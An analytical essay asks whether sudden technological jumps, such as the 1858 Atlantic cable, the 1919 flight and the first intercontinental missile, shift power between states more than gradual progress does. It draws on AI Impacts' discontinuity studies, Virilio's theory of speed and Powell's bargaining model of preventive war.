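# Do sudden jumps in the speed of technology reshape world politics more than gradual improvement?

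## What the claim says: speed, jumps and power

Historians and scholars of international relations have long disagreed about how much technology changes relations between states, and part of the disagreement is about pace. Some writers think the decisive inventions arrive suddenly and make people, weapons, messages or decisions move much faster. Others think that slow improvement, copying and organisation account for most of the change, and that sudden inventions get attention mainly because they make better stories.

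Travel across the North Atlantic sped up both gradually and suddenly. In 1845 the *Great Britain* became the first iron-hulled, screw-driven passenger ship to make the crossing, in 14 days and 21 hours, according to CruiseHabit's *A Brief History of the Blue Riband*. By the 1900s the turbine liners *Lusitania* and *Mauretania* crossed in less than six days. In 1952 the *United States* took 3 days and 12 hours, the fastest crossing by any ocean liner, according to the aviation site AirlineRatings. Crossings thus became about four times faster in a little over a century, a gain of about 1.4 per cent a year. *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel*, by the research group AI Impacts, collects the speed records. Steamships held them for almost eighty years, until the first non-stop flight in 1919, and only one steamship record, set by the *Oregon* in 1884, was as much as ten years ahead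 of the trend.

The speed of messages across the Atlantic jumped in August 1858, when engineers got a telegraph cable working between Britain and North America. Until then, ships had carried every message. The cable worked badly. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* records that Queen Victoria's greeting took sixteen and a half hours to get through and that the cable failed after six weeks; a permanent one followed in 1866. Even so, the greeting crossed about twenty times faster than the *Great Britain* had in 1845. AI Impacts puts the 1858 gain at more than two thousand years of progress at the earlier rate, though that figure depends heavily on how one draws the earlier trend.

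### Four things called speed

People who say that technology is "fast" may mean any of four things. The first is *speed of operation*, how quickly a device does its job, measured, for example, in knots, hours of message delay or minutes left to decide. The second, which soldiers often care about more, is *tempo*, how quickly one side repeats the cycle of observing, deciding and acting, relative to its opponent. The third is the *rate of progress*, how much performance improves from year to year. *Technology Acceleration Intersects the Thirty Years’ Crisis* (2020) quotes a January 2020 speech in which Vladimir Putin used this sense, telling Russia's Federal Assembly that technological change was speeding up many times over. The fourth is how quickly power shifts between states. A *power shift* here means a change in what each state could gain by fighting, and so in what it can demand without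 fighting.

A technology can have a high speed of operation and a low rate of progress. Airliners of the 1970s flew very fast but were barely getting faster. The fastest subsonic Atlantic crossing in AI Impacts' data dates from 1979, and the aircraft was a 1965 design.

Tempo is relative, so it can favour a side whose machines are unexceptional. Brendan Simms and Constance Simms point out in *Rewiring the world* (Engelsberg Ideas) that in the Crimean War of the 1850s, the British and French could reinforce their armies by sea more quickly than the much closer Russians could by land, because the Tsar's railways were so poor. The same ships would have given them little advantage over an enemy with a decent railway.

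Rapid progress does not necessarily shift power either. Britain's *Dreadnought* battleships were a major advance in the early twentieth century, but rival navies quickly copied them. Power can also shift with little technical progress. Simms and Simms attribute the earlier rise of Russia and Prussia to size and organisation, not to any invention their rivals lacked.

### Jumps, faster growth and steep slopes

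A *jump*, or discontinuity, is an advance that achieves at once what would have taken many years on the earlier trend. The cable of 1858, for example, was a jump because it suddenly cut message delay. A *change in growth rate* is a lasting rise or fall in the rate of progress, and it can happen without a jump. If performance has doubled every ten years and starts to double every five, the difference will be hard to notice in the first year, but after thirty years performance will have grown 64-fold instead of eightfold.

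Aviation brought both a jump in speed and faster growth afterwards. The first non-stop flight, at 106 knots, was far faster than any ship. The record then rose by about 4 per cent a year until Concorde reached 1,035 knots in 1973, compared with 1.4 per cent a year for liners, although part of aviation's faster growth came from further jumps.

Technology can also improve rapidly without a sudden jump. Telecommunications capacity has grown enormously since the first telegraphs, yet AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) found no advance more than ten years ahead of the trend in bandwidth-distance product (roughly, how much information a link carries times how far) between 1840 and 2015. AI Impacts has since warned that the page contains uncorrected errors, which it thinks are unlikely to affect that conclusion. Telegraphy is therefore a huge jump on one measure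 but part of a smooth trend on another, so anyone who calls a technology "discontinuous" has to name the measure.

### What might change

"Power relations" is just as loose. The most familiar outcome is who holds power: which states can coerce which others, and by how much.

Another is what Barry Buzan, Charles Jones and Richard Little called *interaction capacity*, meaning how far, how fast and how cheaply the units of an international system can reach and affect one another. Butcher and Griffiths (2020), in *War, interaction capacity, and the structures of state systems*, quote a later version of the definition, "the amount of transportation, communication, and organizational capability" in the system. They add that interaction capacity limits how often states deal with one another but does not determine whether they trade or fight. Land transport in Europe hardly got faster before the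 late eighteenth century, yet military competition among the great powers rose and fell throughout. In West Africa, the arrival of guns and the end of the slave trade in 1807 changed military competition, although goods and people still moved as slowly as before.

Buzan and Lawson (2015) argue in *Shrinking the Planet* that railways, steamships, canals between oceans and the telegraph transformed interaction capacity in the nineteenth century, making a sharper break with earlier history than anything in the twentieth. This is strong evidence that faster movement matters, but weaker evidence that jumps do, because the break they describe took decades and combined sudden technologies such as the telegraph cable with gradual ones such as the steamship.

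The last outcome is order within societies. Gunpowder made knights redundant, and printing fuelled the Reformation, though Simms and Simms argue that neither did much to the main power struggles of their day. Butcher and Griffiths offer a more exact account of how cheaper movement could reach inside a state. Take an imperial centre that can either accept tribute from a local ruler or send its own officials to collect taxes. Let *D* be the resources of the territory, *t* the share that the centre can claim and *m* the fraction of the tribute that arrives after the local ruler and the middlemen have kept some back. Tribute then yields *mtD*. Direct collection yields the full *tD* minus a fixed cost *d* for roads, garrisons and officials. The centre does better with direct rule when

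*d* < (1 − *m*)*tD*.

Better transport lowers *d*, and the trade that comes with it raises *D*, so both favour direct rule. Foreign threats do not appear in the inequality, because the security gained by controlling a territory's foreign policy is the same under either arrangement. But threats can weaken the local ruler's bargaining position, so that he accepts direct rule where the centre already wanted it.

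Butcher and Griffiths compare two states that both faced growing military competition around 1800. The Oyo Empire in West Africa had no wheeled transport, and caravans in the nearby Asante Empire travelled at most eight to ten miles a day. Oyo continued to rely on tribute and eventually collapsed. Mysore, in the better-connected south of India, centralised its tax administration under Tipu Sultan. Two cases cannot establish much, and Butcher and Griffiths themselves call them "plausibility probes", but the model at least specifies which quantity speed is supposed to change.

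### Two worlds, one level of technology

Suppose that in two worlds some military or economic capability rises a hundredfold over twenty years. In the first, the whole gain arrives overnight on the last day, while in the second the capability grows by about 26 per cent a year. The claim about jumps is that power relations change more in the first world.

Setting the question up this way separates the pace of an advance from its size. The cable and the liners differ in both, since the cable's first message was already a bigger gain in speed than a century of shipbuilding produced. If the cable changed politics more, that may only show that large advances matter more than small ones. The comparison also has to hold constant who gets the new technology. A jump that reaches every state at once may barely change their relative positions, while one that a single state keeps to itself for ten years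 may change them much more. The two cases should still differ in the chance to adapt. People in the gradual world have had twenty years of working with half-finished versions, and any effect of suddenness presumably comes from the lack of those years.

"More" is also ambiguous. It could mean a larger change, with states ending up further from where they started, a more violent change, or a longer-lasting one. These need not go together. A jump might start a war that leaves the ranking of states much as it was, while slow growth might overturn the ranking without a battle. A technology may also affect only the timing of a change. Such an effect looks enormous to the people living through it but much smaller a century later. The Ottomans had better siege artillery than their rivals, for example, but on Simms and Simms's reading it sped up an advance that had begun long before.

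Three positions run through the debate.

- The *jump thesis* holds that the sudden world sees the greater change, since rivals have no time to copy, adapt or bargain. Andrew Krepinevich's theory of military revolutions is a well-known version. Policy writers put it more loosely: in *Technology Acceleration Intersects the Thirty Years’ Crisis*, the incoming editor of the journal *Orbis* told strategists to prepare for "sudden, major, discontinuous changes". His examples of recent shocks were the COVID-19 pandemic and an oil price war, which are reasons to expect surprises and have little to do with jumps in technology.
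- The *gradualist thesis* holds that the final level, its spread and the organisation around it matter far more than the path, and that states grow at uneven rates whatever their inventors do. Simms and Simms take a strong line here: they think that numbers and industrial capacity decided both world wars. They allow one large exception, Western conquest in America, Africa and Asia, which they say rested on a technological imbalance. That imbalance lasted for centuries, so the exception favours technology in general more clearly than it favours jumps.
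- The *threshold thesis* accepts that technology mostly improves smoothly but expects its political effects to come in steps. Aircraft range grew bit by bit, and at some point an aeroplane could cross the English Channel. The press baron Lord Northcliffe saw this coming in 1906 and declared that England was no longer an island. The inequality above behaves in the same way, because *d* can fall a little every year and the best form of rule still flips at one particular point. Crossing a threshold need not overturn the old order, though. Simms and Simms reply to Northcliffe that the likeliest bases for an air attack on England lay in northern France and the Low Countries, exactly where British strategists had always worried about an enemy.

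### Virilio: power as control of speed

The French urbanist and theorist Paul Virilio makes the most sweeping claim about the link between speed and power. In *Speed and Politics*, Virilio (1977) proposed a field called dromology, from the Greek *dromos*, a racecourse. He argues that naval powers learned to treat speed as a weapon because the open ocean puts no permanent obstacle in the way of movement, and that England, with the leading navy, put its effort into building fast engines. He thinks England's economic superiority followed from this, and he concludes that there was no industrial revolution, "only a 'dromocratic revolution'", meaning a revolution in rule by speed. He also attributes Western dominance over more numerous peoples to the West's greater speed. In a passage from *Pure War*, quoted in *Dromocratic teletopy and status of man*, he says that power depends first on speed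 and that wealth comes afterwards.

The book ends with nuclear weapons. Virilio argues that once a missile can reach any place from any other, holding territory no longer gives a state more time to respond, and states compete over minutes of warning instead. He says the superpowers had fifteen minutes in 1962, that Soviet missiles in Cuba threatened to cut the American figure to thirty seconds, and that by 1972 the normal warning was ten minutes for ballistic missiles and two for weapons on satellites. (A missile could not fly from Cuba to Washington in thirty seconds, so the figure could at most describe the time left after detection.) If warning falls below a minute, he expects heads of state to lose the decision to computers. He reads the first US–Soviet arms limitation agreement as an attempt to keep that decision in human hands.

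Virilio uses "speed" for three different things: speed of operation (England's engines), the rate of progress (the demand that a faster engine replace each new one), and tempo (the missile crisis). He then treats power as if it followed from each of them, and never says what it would mean for his argument if a fast state lost. The Pacific War is an awkward case for him, since Simms and Simms attribute Japan's defeat chiefly to the number of planes and ships that the United States could build. Kellner, who admires much of the work, objects in *Virilio, War, and Technology* that Virilio never sets out a systematic theory of technology and that he replaces Marx's economic determinism with a military and technological one. Salon (1998) quotes a harsher verdict from the physicists Alan Sokal and Jean Bricmont, that Virilio shows how to package "a banal observation in sophisticated terminology",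 though their complaint was about borrowed scientific jargon and does not address his history.

Virilio's later work partly names a mechanism. In *The Administration of Fear* (2012), as Karatzogianni and Robinson describe it in *Virilio's Parting Song* (2019), speed acts on society through emotions such as fear, panic and hatred. This causal path is hard to measure. The argument about warning time is more promising because it leads to the definite prediction that governments will hand the decision to fire to junior officers or machines as warning time shrinks. It is also closer to the threshold thesis than to the jump thesis, because Virilio describes missiles and detection systems that keep improving, and a "critical threshold" beyond which there is no room for human political decision.

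## How jumps are measured, and why speed records have so many

Judging whether jumps reshape politics first requires deciding which advances were jumps and how big they were. AI Impacts developed a method for this while trying to judge whether AI might improve suddenly.

### Turning an advance into years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* begins with a metric, such as the amount of cotton one person can gin in a day. The researchers collect record values over time and decide what the earlier trend was, usually linear, with the same number of units added each year, or exponential, with the same percentage added each year. They convert the new advance into years of progress at the earlier rate, then subtract the years that passed since the previous record.

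Suppose the last record, set five years ago, stood at 600 units, and progress had been running at 2 units a year. A new machine reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, but only five years have passed, so the jump is

(800 − 600) / 2 − 5 = 95 years.

For an exponential trend with growth rate *g*, the size of a jump in years is ln(new/old)/*g*, minus the years that passed. Two units a year on 600 is a growth rate of a third of one per cent, and treating the same history as exponential growth at that rate gives a jump of about 81 years.

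AI Impacts calls a jump *large* if it is worth at least 100 years of earlier progress. It calls a jump *robust* if a researcher judges that the new point clearly leaves an established trend, rather than following data so sparse or noisy that almost any next value would have been unsurprising. This judgement is necessary because the arithmetic alone would make Columbus's second voyage in 1493 a jump of 1,465 years in the speed of crossing the Atlantic. AI Impacts attributes that result to chance, the crew's experience, and the fact that this time they intended to sail to where they landed.

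The measure has two peculiarities that matter for arguments about power. The first is that it subtracts the years that passed. If a technology doesn't improve for a century and then makes a century's worth of expected progress in a day, AI Impacts counts no jump, because the technology is back on schedule. The measure could therefore give the sudden world in the earlier thought experiment a score of zero. This would happen if the capability had previously grown at the gradual world's rate, because the overnight gain would then be exactly on trend.

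The other reason is that the same advance equals more years of progress in a slow-moving field. Where a technology improves by 1.4 per cent a year, as the liners did, a fourfold gain equals 100 years of progress. At 4 per cent a year, a 100-year jump takes a fiftyfold gain. AI Impacts scores even Concorde as a jump of only 19 years.

### The ten events

AI Impacts started with about ninety suggestions and studied 38 trends in 21 areas of technology. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) lists 88 jumps of more than ten years, from 63 events. Only 20 of the jumps were robust, and only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust.

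| Event | Metric | Approximate jump (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, c. 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second working cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of passengers and military payloads | 351 |
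| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of military payloads | 500 |
| The ceramic superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends contained at least one large robust jump. On average, these jumps supplied 14 per cent of the progress in a trend, or 38 per cent in the trends that had one. The rest came from smaller or less clear-cut steps. This supports the gradualists' account of how technology improves, especially since AI Impacts was looking for jumps. But these figures measure only technical progress, and one large jump could have greater political consequences than many small steps.

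### Why the Atlantic has four of them

Four of the ten events are records for crossing the Atlantic: the two cables, the 1919 flight and the Soviet R-7 missile of 1957. They come from three overlapping trends, for passengers, short messages and military payloads. Ships carried all three until 1858. Passengers and payloads shared a single record until 1957, so the 1919 flight counts in both of those trends.

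Grace (2020) offers an explanation for much of the cluster in *Discontinuous progress in history*. A machine cannot hold an Atlantic speed record until it can cross the ocean, however fast it is over shorter distances. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly what the record-holding liner averaged in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a jump. (Comparing a top speed with an average also overstates the aeroplane's lead.) But the first aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet, and the crossing needed a range of about 1,600 miles.

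Over the next sixteen years aircraft gained both range and speed, but none of this progress showed in the Atlantic record. Then in June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about sixteen hours, roughly four times faster than the best liner, and the accumulated gain in speed entered the record all at once. An aeroplane had crossed in stages a few weeks earlier, but it took more than ten days, longer than the best liner.

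Aircraft speed records support this account. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* finds no jump of more than ten years around 1919. The only one between 1903 and 1976 was a British jet's record in 1956, which was worth 19 years of progress.

The threshold for a ballistic missile is stricter, because its range depends on its speed. It flies unpowered for most of its path, so the rocket must give it enough speed at the start to cover the whole distance. Leaving out air resistance and the curvature of the earth, a projectile launched at 45 degrees with speed *v* lands at a distance of *v*²/*g*, where *g* is now the acceleration due to gravity. A missile therefore needs a launch speed of about 5 kilometres a second to cover 1,600 miles, and the horizontal part of that speed is about 7,000 knots. The Lockheed Constellation airliner had set an Atlantic record in 1945 at 288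 knots.

According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery*, the R-7 probably flew at about 10,000 knots. The exact speed is uncertain, but this hardly affects whether the missile counts as a jump of at least 100 years. For the jump to be smaller, the missile would have had to fly at under 2,314 knots horizontally, and at that speed it would have come down within 300 kilometres. Grace roughly calculates that the first missiles cut the minimum flight time for a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes.

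Someone could have predicted this jump, though not from the Atlantic record alone. Rockets were gaining speed faster than aeroplanes were, and anyone who followed their progress could have worked out how fast a rocket would have to fly to cross an ocean, and so how large the jump would be. The date was harder to predict than the size because it depended on how quickly rockets went on improving. Grace claims only that such a forecast was plausible, and she does not name anyone who made it.

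The cables fit the pattern less neatly. Samuel Morse had sent his first telegram fourteen years before the 1858 cable, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (2017), and telegraphs on land had outpaced ships from the start, but they could not cross the ocean. The first working cable would have been an enormous jump in almost any year, because there was no hidden, gradual gain in speed before it. Its timing depended a good deal on money and persistence. After the 1858 cable failed, its promoter, Cyrus Field, took until 1864 to raise the capital for another attempt.

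A vehicle must be able to cross the ocean before its speed counts as an Atlantic record. The land speed record has no such requirement, and AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years' progress in it when it treated the whole history as one linear trend. The number of jumps in Atlantic records therefore depends on the need to cross an ocean as much as on engines. The aeroplane and the missile also give the clearest technical support to the threshold thesis. A government that tracked range as well as speed had years of notice, which weakens the argument that jumps leave rivals no time to adapt.

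### The same invention on another measure

The cable's 2,085-year jump depends partly on the length of the message. AI Impacts used a 140-character message, a choice it calls somewhat arbitrary. Queen Victoria's 1858 greeting was slow to transmit even though it was only 98 words long, and Grace estimates that a text of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The Council on Foreign Relations puts the older route at twelve days by ship and land. That would raise the break-even length to about 1,760 words, or a few pages, so the first cable was still no improvement for long diplomatic dispatches.

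*Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) suggests that the first version of a new technology almost always has very little practical value, and that rapid improvement follows. Korzekwa says he has not checked this pattern rigorously, but it fits the cable and an aeroplane that could fly only hundreds of feet. A speed record marks the first success, which may come years before anyone can rely on the technology.

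The total bandwidth of cables under the Atlantic never jumped more than ten years ahead of its previous trend between 1956 and 2018, according to AI Impacts, even though cables switched from copper to optical fibre in that period. Bandwidth grew faster between 1996 and 2001, then stagnated for about fifteen years. AI Impacts suspects that over-investment during the dot-com boom caused both.

Nuclear weapons show the widest gap between two measures, explosive power by weight and explosive power per dollar. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives went from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 had about 4,500 times the power of TNT for its weight. But AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* finds no clear gain in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 prices, an early bomb cost about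 $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 with the cost of the wartime programme spread over the nine bombs built by 1946. TNT itself cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. AI Impacts calls this evidence weak, and the comparison is uneven because the nuclear figures cover more than the explosive, while the TNT figure covers only the explosive.

Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, guesses that progress is smoother on the measures people care about most, because people look for every small improvement in them. Competition for the Blue Riband, the title held by the fastest Atlantic liner, is a fair example, as the record rose gradually for almost seventy years. The wider data also fit this guess. AI Impacts classed 16 of its 38 trends as product features, such as ship size, that are desirable but not the main point of the product. Those trends averaged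 4.6 jumps each, against 0.7 for the rest.

Two of the ten large jumps seem to have improved one feature at the expense of others. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and lost money for years before it became a cable layer. The Paris Gun threw shells 25 miles into the air to hit Paris from 75 miles away, but the shells were small, the barrel wore out quickly, and the gun could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city. Grace suspects that Germany could have built such a gun earlier but had not thought it worth the trouble.

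Governments want speed and explosive power for what they can do with them, so if Grace's guess is right, records of either exaggerate how suddenly a country's power changes. She allows that nuclear weapons may be an exception. With them, one aircraft could do the work of a whole fleet of bombers. Aircraft and crews cost much more than the bombs they carried, so the cost of delivering an attack may have fallen more abruptly than the cost of the explosive.

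### Jumps and faster growth tend to come together

Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of those a sharp change coincided with a jump. The highest known superconducting temperature rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the jump of 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Aircraft speed records rose by 16 miles an hour each year before 1956 and by 129 afterwards. Grace describes the overall pattern as a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds, a jump is a sign that more fast progress is probably coming.

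Part of the overlap may come from the method. When growth speeds up and records are rare, the first new record will lie well above the old trend and look like a jump, even if progress in between was smooth. The Pyramid of Djoser may be an example. It stood 62.5 metres high, and within about a century the Egyptians had reached 146.5 metres. Grace thinks the change in growth rate was the more basic event and Djoser was just its start.

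When a jump and faster growth arrive together, a political change over the next thirty years could be due to either, which is a difficulty for the jump thesis. Land speed is one of the few records in which the two are partly separate. Around the time the first jet-powered cars appeared in the 1960s, the record's yearly gain rose from 1.8 miles an hour to 164, yet no record came more than ten years ahead of a single linear trend.

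### Selection and curve fitting

AI Impacts found its cases by asking for examples on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty for them, and searching online for graphs with abrupt changes. Because this method favors technologies that jumped, AI Impacts treats its results as a loose upper bound on how common large jumps are in similar technologies. The bias matters less for explaining individual jumps, such as the flight of 1919, than for estimating how often to expect them.

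A deeper problem is that drawing the earlier trend takes judgement, which can change the size of almost any jump. The 1919 flight was a jump of 351 years if liners had been gaining about 0.2 knots a year. If they had instead been gaining 1.4 per cent a year, the fourfold rise in speed was worth about 100 years of progress. Ten years had passed since the last liner record in the data, so the jump shrinks to about 90 years and is no longer large. Optical fibre was a jump of 27 years in telecommunications performance if earlier growth was exponential, but no jump if the growth rate was itself rising, which AI Impacts thinks is the better fit.

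Ships are the extreme case. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the size of large warships followed something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever more steeply until it becomes infinite at a particular date. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size*, the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve. However, the curve became infinite in the late 1860s, about a decade after the *Great Eastern*, so even a ship of unlimited size could not have been much further ahead. In fact, on many measures, nobody built a bigger ship for about forty years, so the curve does little to explain the jump.

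Nuño Sempere investigated jumps separately in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, using the time it takes to travel round the world. He calculated each jump twice, first counting every day saved as equal progress and then every halving of the time.

| New record | Jump in years, counting time saved | Jump in years, counting halvings |
|---|---|---|
| 1586, later expeditions | 203 | 240 |
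| 1870, liners and trains | 740 | 1,986 |
| 1931, aeroplane | 11 | 40.5 |
| 1961, Yuri Gagarin in orbit | 1 | 27.5 |

Gagarin's flight was about eighteen times faster than the previous record but saved only 31 hours, or about five years' progress at the earlier rate of roughly six hours a year. Sempere prefers to count how many times the record has halved, because a trend measured in hours per year eventually predicts negative journey times. His data are best for 1870 to 1961, so the very large figure for 1870 is less reliable than the one for 1931. He also points out that nobody could have predicted rockets by extending the trend for ships, which is consistent with Grace's view that forecasters have to watch the new technology.

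The choice between counting hours saved and comparing speeds matters for the Atlantic as well. Alcock and Brown saved about two days over a liner covering the same distance, while the missile of 1957 saved less than fourteen hours between Moscow and New York. The aeroplane saved more time, but the missile was 35 times faster than what came before and the aeroplane only four times faster. Neither comparison measures the time left for a decision, which was Virilio's concern and for which the important number is the 24 minutes the missile still took.

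## Why a sudden power shift may be more dangerous than a slow one of the same size

Large technical jumps may be rare, but one that started a war between great powers would matter a great deal. Political scientists have a precise argument for why one state's sudden rise is more likely to cause war than a slow rise to the same level. The best-known version, in Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), starts with the question of why states fight at all. War destroys things that both sides value, so two states that know their chances of winning should be able to find a settlement that leaves each better off than fighting.

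### A prize, a war and a deal

Suppose a rising state and a declining state divide a prize worth 1 in every period, such as the yearly income from a disputed territory. If they fight, the rising state wins everything with probability *p*, and the declining state does with probability 1 − *p*. War also destroys a share *d* of the prize in that period and every later one.

On average, fighting gives the rising state *p*(1 − *d*) a year and the declining state (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). These add up to 1 − *d*, so peace leaves an extra *d* for them to share. If *p* is 0.4 and *d* is 0.2, war is worth 0.32 a year to the rising state and 0.48 to the declining one. Both therefore prefer any deal that gives the rising state between 0.32 and 0.52 to war. If *p* were 0.7, the range would be 0.56 to 0.76. The range moves with the balance of power but is always *d* wide, so an unequal balance cannot explain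 war by itself.

Many scholars explain war by uncertainty. A state that doesn't know how strong or determined its opponent is may offer too little to avoid a war. Powell accepts that this happens. But in the standard models of this kind, a state that knew exactly what would satisfy its opponent would always concede it. He thinks Britain in 1939 doesn't fit these models, because the British became more willing to fight as they learned more about what Hitler wanted. So he assumes that both states know everything relevant, and asks why they might still fight.

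### Powell's condition

His answer is a *commitment problem*. A state that will be stronger later cannot credibly promise not to use that strength, because no court can enforce the promise.

The model uses a discount factor, δ, to compare present and future gains. Income of 1 next year is worth δ today, so a patient state has a δ close to 1. The whole stream of prizes, starting this year, is worth 1/(1 − δ) today.

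Now suppose both states know that *p* will rise by Δ next year and then stay there. The declining state reasons as follows.

1. Fighting now is worth (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)/(1 − δ).
2. If it keeps the peace, the most the rising state can give it this year is the whole prize, 1.
3. From next year, the rising state could get (*p* + Δ)(1 − *d*) a year by fighting, so it will accept no less, whatever it promises today. That leaves at most 1 − (*p* + Δ)(1 − *d*) a year for the declining state.
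4. The declining state therefore fights if

(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)/(1 − δ) > 1 + δ[1 − (*p* + Δ)(1 − *d*)]/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and letting δ approach 1 reduces this, for very patient states, to

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

The declining state fights if the rising state's gain from one period of waiting is larger than what war would destroy. Powell's general condition covers other ways of using force too. Let *B* be the value of the whole stream of prizes, and let *M*₁(*t*) and *M*₂(*t*) be what the rising and declining states can each secure by force at time *t*. Bargaining breaks down when

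δ*M*₁(*t* + 1) − *M*₁(*t*) > *B* − [*M*₁(*t*) + *M*₂(*t*)].

The left side measures the power shift in one period. The right side is the *bargaining surplus*, the part of the prize that neither state could secure by force but that they can share if they stay at peace.

With *d* = 0.2, a very patient declining state will fight if *p* rises by more than 0.25 in one period. If *p* rises from 0.4 to 0.7, the state gets an average of 0.48 a year by fighting at once. By waiting, it gets at most the whole prize for one year and 0.44 a year after that. Fighting is better if δ is above 0.52/0.56, or about 0.93, meaning that the state discounts the future by less than about 7.7 per cent a year.

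If *p* instead rises by 0.03 a year for ten years, no single year's rise comes near the 0.25 that Powell's condition requires. The declining state can look further ahead, but the rising state can offer it the whole prize for ten years before the declining state's share falls to 0.44. Fighting at the start is better for the declining state only if δ¹⁰ is above 0.52/0.56, which means δ above about 0.993, or a discount rate below about 0.75 per cent a year.

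A government that discounted the future at 3 per cent a year would therefore fight over the sudden rise and accept the gradual one, even though both end at 0.7. The slow rise is safer because the rising state has time to compensate its rival in advance for what it will later demand.

### Slow shifts can cause war too

The gradualists can use the same arithmetic to reply. If the rise takes *n* years, war follows when δⁿ is above 0.52/0.56. For any *n*, a δ close enough to 1 meets that condition, so for patient enough states the total rise matters rather than its speed.

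Colin Krainin argues in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* that slow but persistent shifts can also lead a declining state to attack, and that the war may come only after a delay. A delay could arise in a variation on the example, where *p* stays at 0.4 for nine years and everyone knows that it will then jump to 0.7. The two states can share the prize peacefully during those years, because fighting earlier would only bring the destruction forward. The danger comes just before the jump, so a long peace is not evidence that the states have solved their problem.

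The one-year version of the argument works only if power shifts very fast or war destroys very little. Suppose a great power's chance of winning rises by 0.07 in a year. For patient states, Powell's condition would then hold only if war destroyed less than about 6.5 per cent of what the states are fighting over, which would be remarkably little for a war between great powers. If power seldom shifts faster than that, the one-year version explains few such wars, and the argument depends on leaders looking several years ahead.

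It is hard to establish how far ahead governments look, because nobody can observe their discount rates. In the example, a rise spread over thirty years leads to war only if the declining state discounts the future by less than about 0.25 per cent a year, and few leaders can care that much about their successors.

But the result also depends heavily on how destructive war is. If war destroyed only 5 per cent of the prize, the ten-year rise would cause war at any discount rate below about 4.5 per cent. A state that expects to win quickly and with few losses may attack over a fairly slow shift. Using a different model, Kim and Morrow likewise found in 1992 that wars over shifting power become more likely as the expected losses from fighting fall.

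They think anticipated shifts are less dangerous than theories of rising and falling powers usually suggest. A dissatisfied state can press its demands as it grows stronger, and its rivals should grant them, so grievances don't build up into a major war. On their account, a power shift may set off a small war, which becomes a big one only when other powers join in. They cite the First World War, which began with Austria's declaration of war on Serbia. If they are right, the size of a war depends more on alliances and linked disputes than on how fast power was shifting when it began.

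### The jump has to be foreseen

A declining state can attack in time only if it sees the shift coming. If an invention surprises everybody and raises *p* from 0.4 to 0.7 overnight, the declining state had no reason to fight the day before. Afterward, any division that gives the rising state between 0.56 and 0.76 is better than war for both. An unforeseen jump may still cause wars through confusion or miscalculation, but it doesn't create Powell's commitment problem. The dangerous kind of shift is sudden but predictable. The first intercontinental missile may have been an example, since its speed could plausibly have been forecast.

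Fast-acting weapons can also cause a sudden power shift, even when no technology is improving. Suppose a state wins with probability *p* + *f* if it strikes first and *p* − *f* if its opponent does. A state that negotiates gives up some of its strength, because its opponent then has the chance to strike first. Powell shows that for patient states, peace breaks down if 2*f*(1 − *d*) is greater than *d*. If *d* = 0.2, this happens when a state's chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher if it strikes first than if it is attacked first. Historians have long argued about whether railway mobilisation created this kind of pressure in 1914.

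A model by James Fearon comes closest to comparing smooth and sudden changes directly. In it, two states divide territory that makes its owner stronger, so each concession weakens the state that makes it and leads to another demand. Fearon found that the weaker state never fights, even if it eventually loses everything, as long as a small concession causes only a small change in power. Each time, the stronger state demands just enough to leave its opponent indifferent between giving way and fighting.

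Powell then adds a mountain pass that gives its owner a sudden military advantage. The state that holds it may now fight rather than give it up. In Fearon's original version, any jump in power can cause war if the states are patient enough. Powell thinks this result depends on treating war as a one-off loss, which becomes trivial next to an endless stream of income. If war destroys a lasting share of the prize, the jump has to be at least *d*/(1 − *d*) to cause war, which is again 25 percentage points when *d* is 0.2. This supports a limited form of the threshold thesis, in which a sudden jump in power can cause a war that a gradual shift would not, but only if the jump is large.

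A state may prefer war even when power is not shifting. Powell points out that arming costs money, so a state might attack a rival because deterring it forever would cost more than trying to eliminate it. In 1953, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union might "drive us to war".

### Why states do not simply trade away the danger

In all these models, the rising state cannot prevent a war that leaves it worse off. It might be able to if it gave up some of its future strength. In the one-year example, a treaty that capped *p* at 0.65 would limit the rise to 0.25, and the declining state would no longer gain by attacking. The rising state could then expect at least 0.52 a year, compared with 0.32 from a war fought now.

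Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, models two states that negotiate over territory and also over the military resources that determine who would win a war. Chadefaux proves that they never fight, however large or fast the power shift would otherwise have been. A rapid shift therefore doesn't explain a war between two states unless something also kept them from negotiating over the shift itself.

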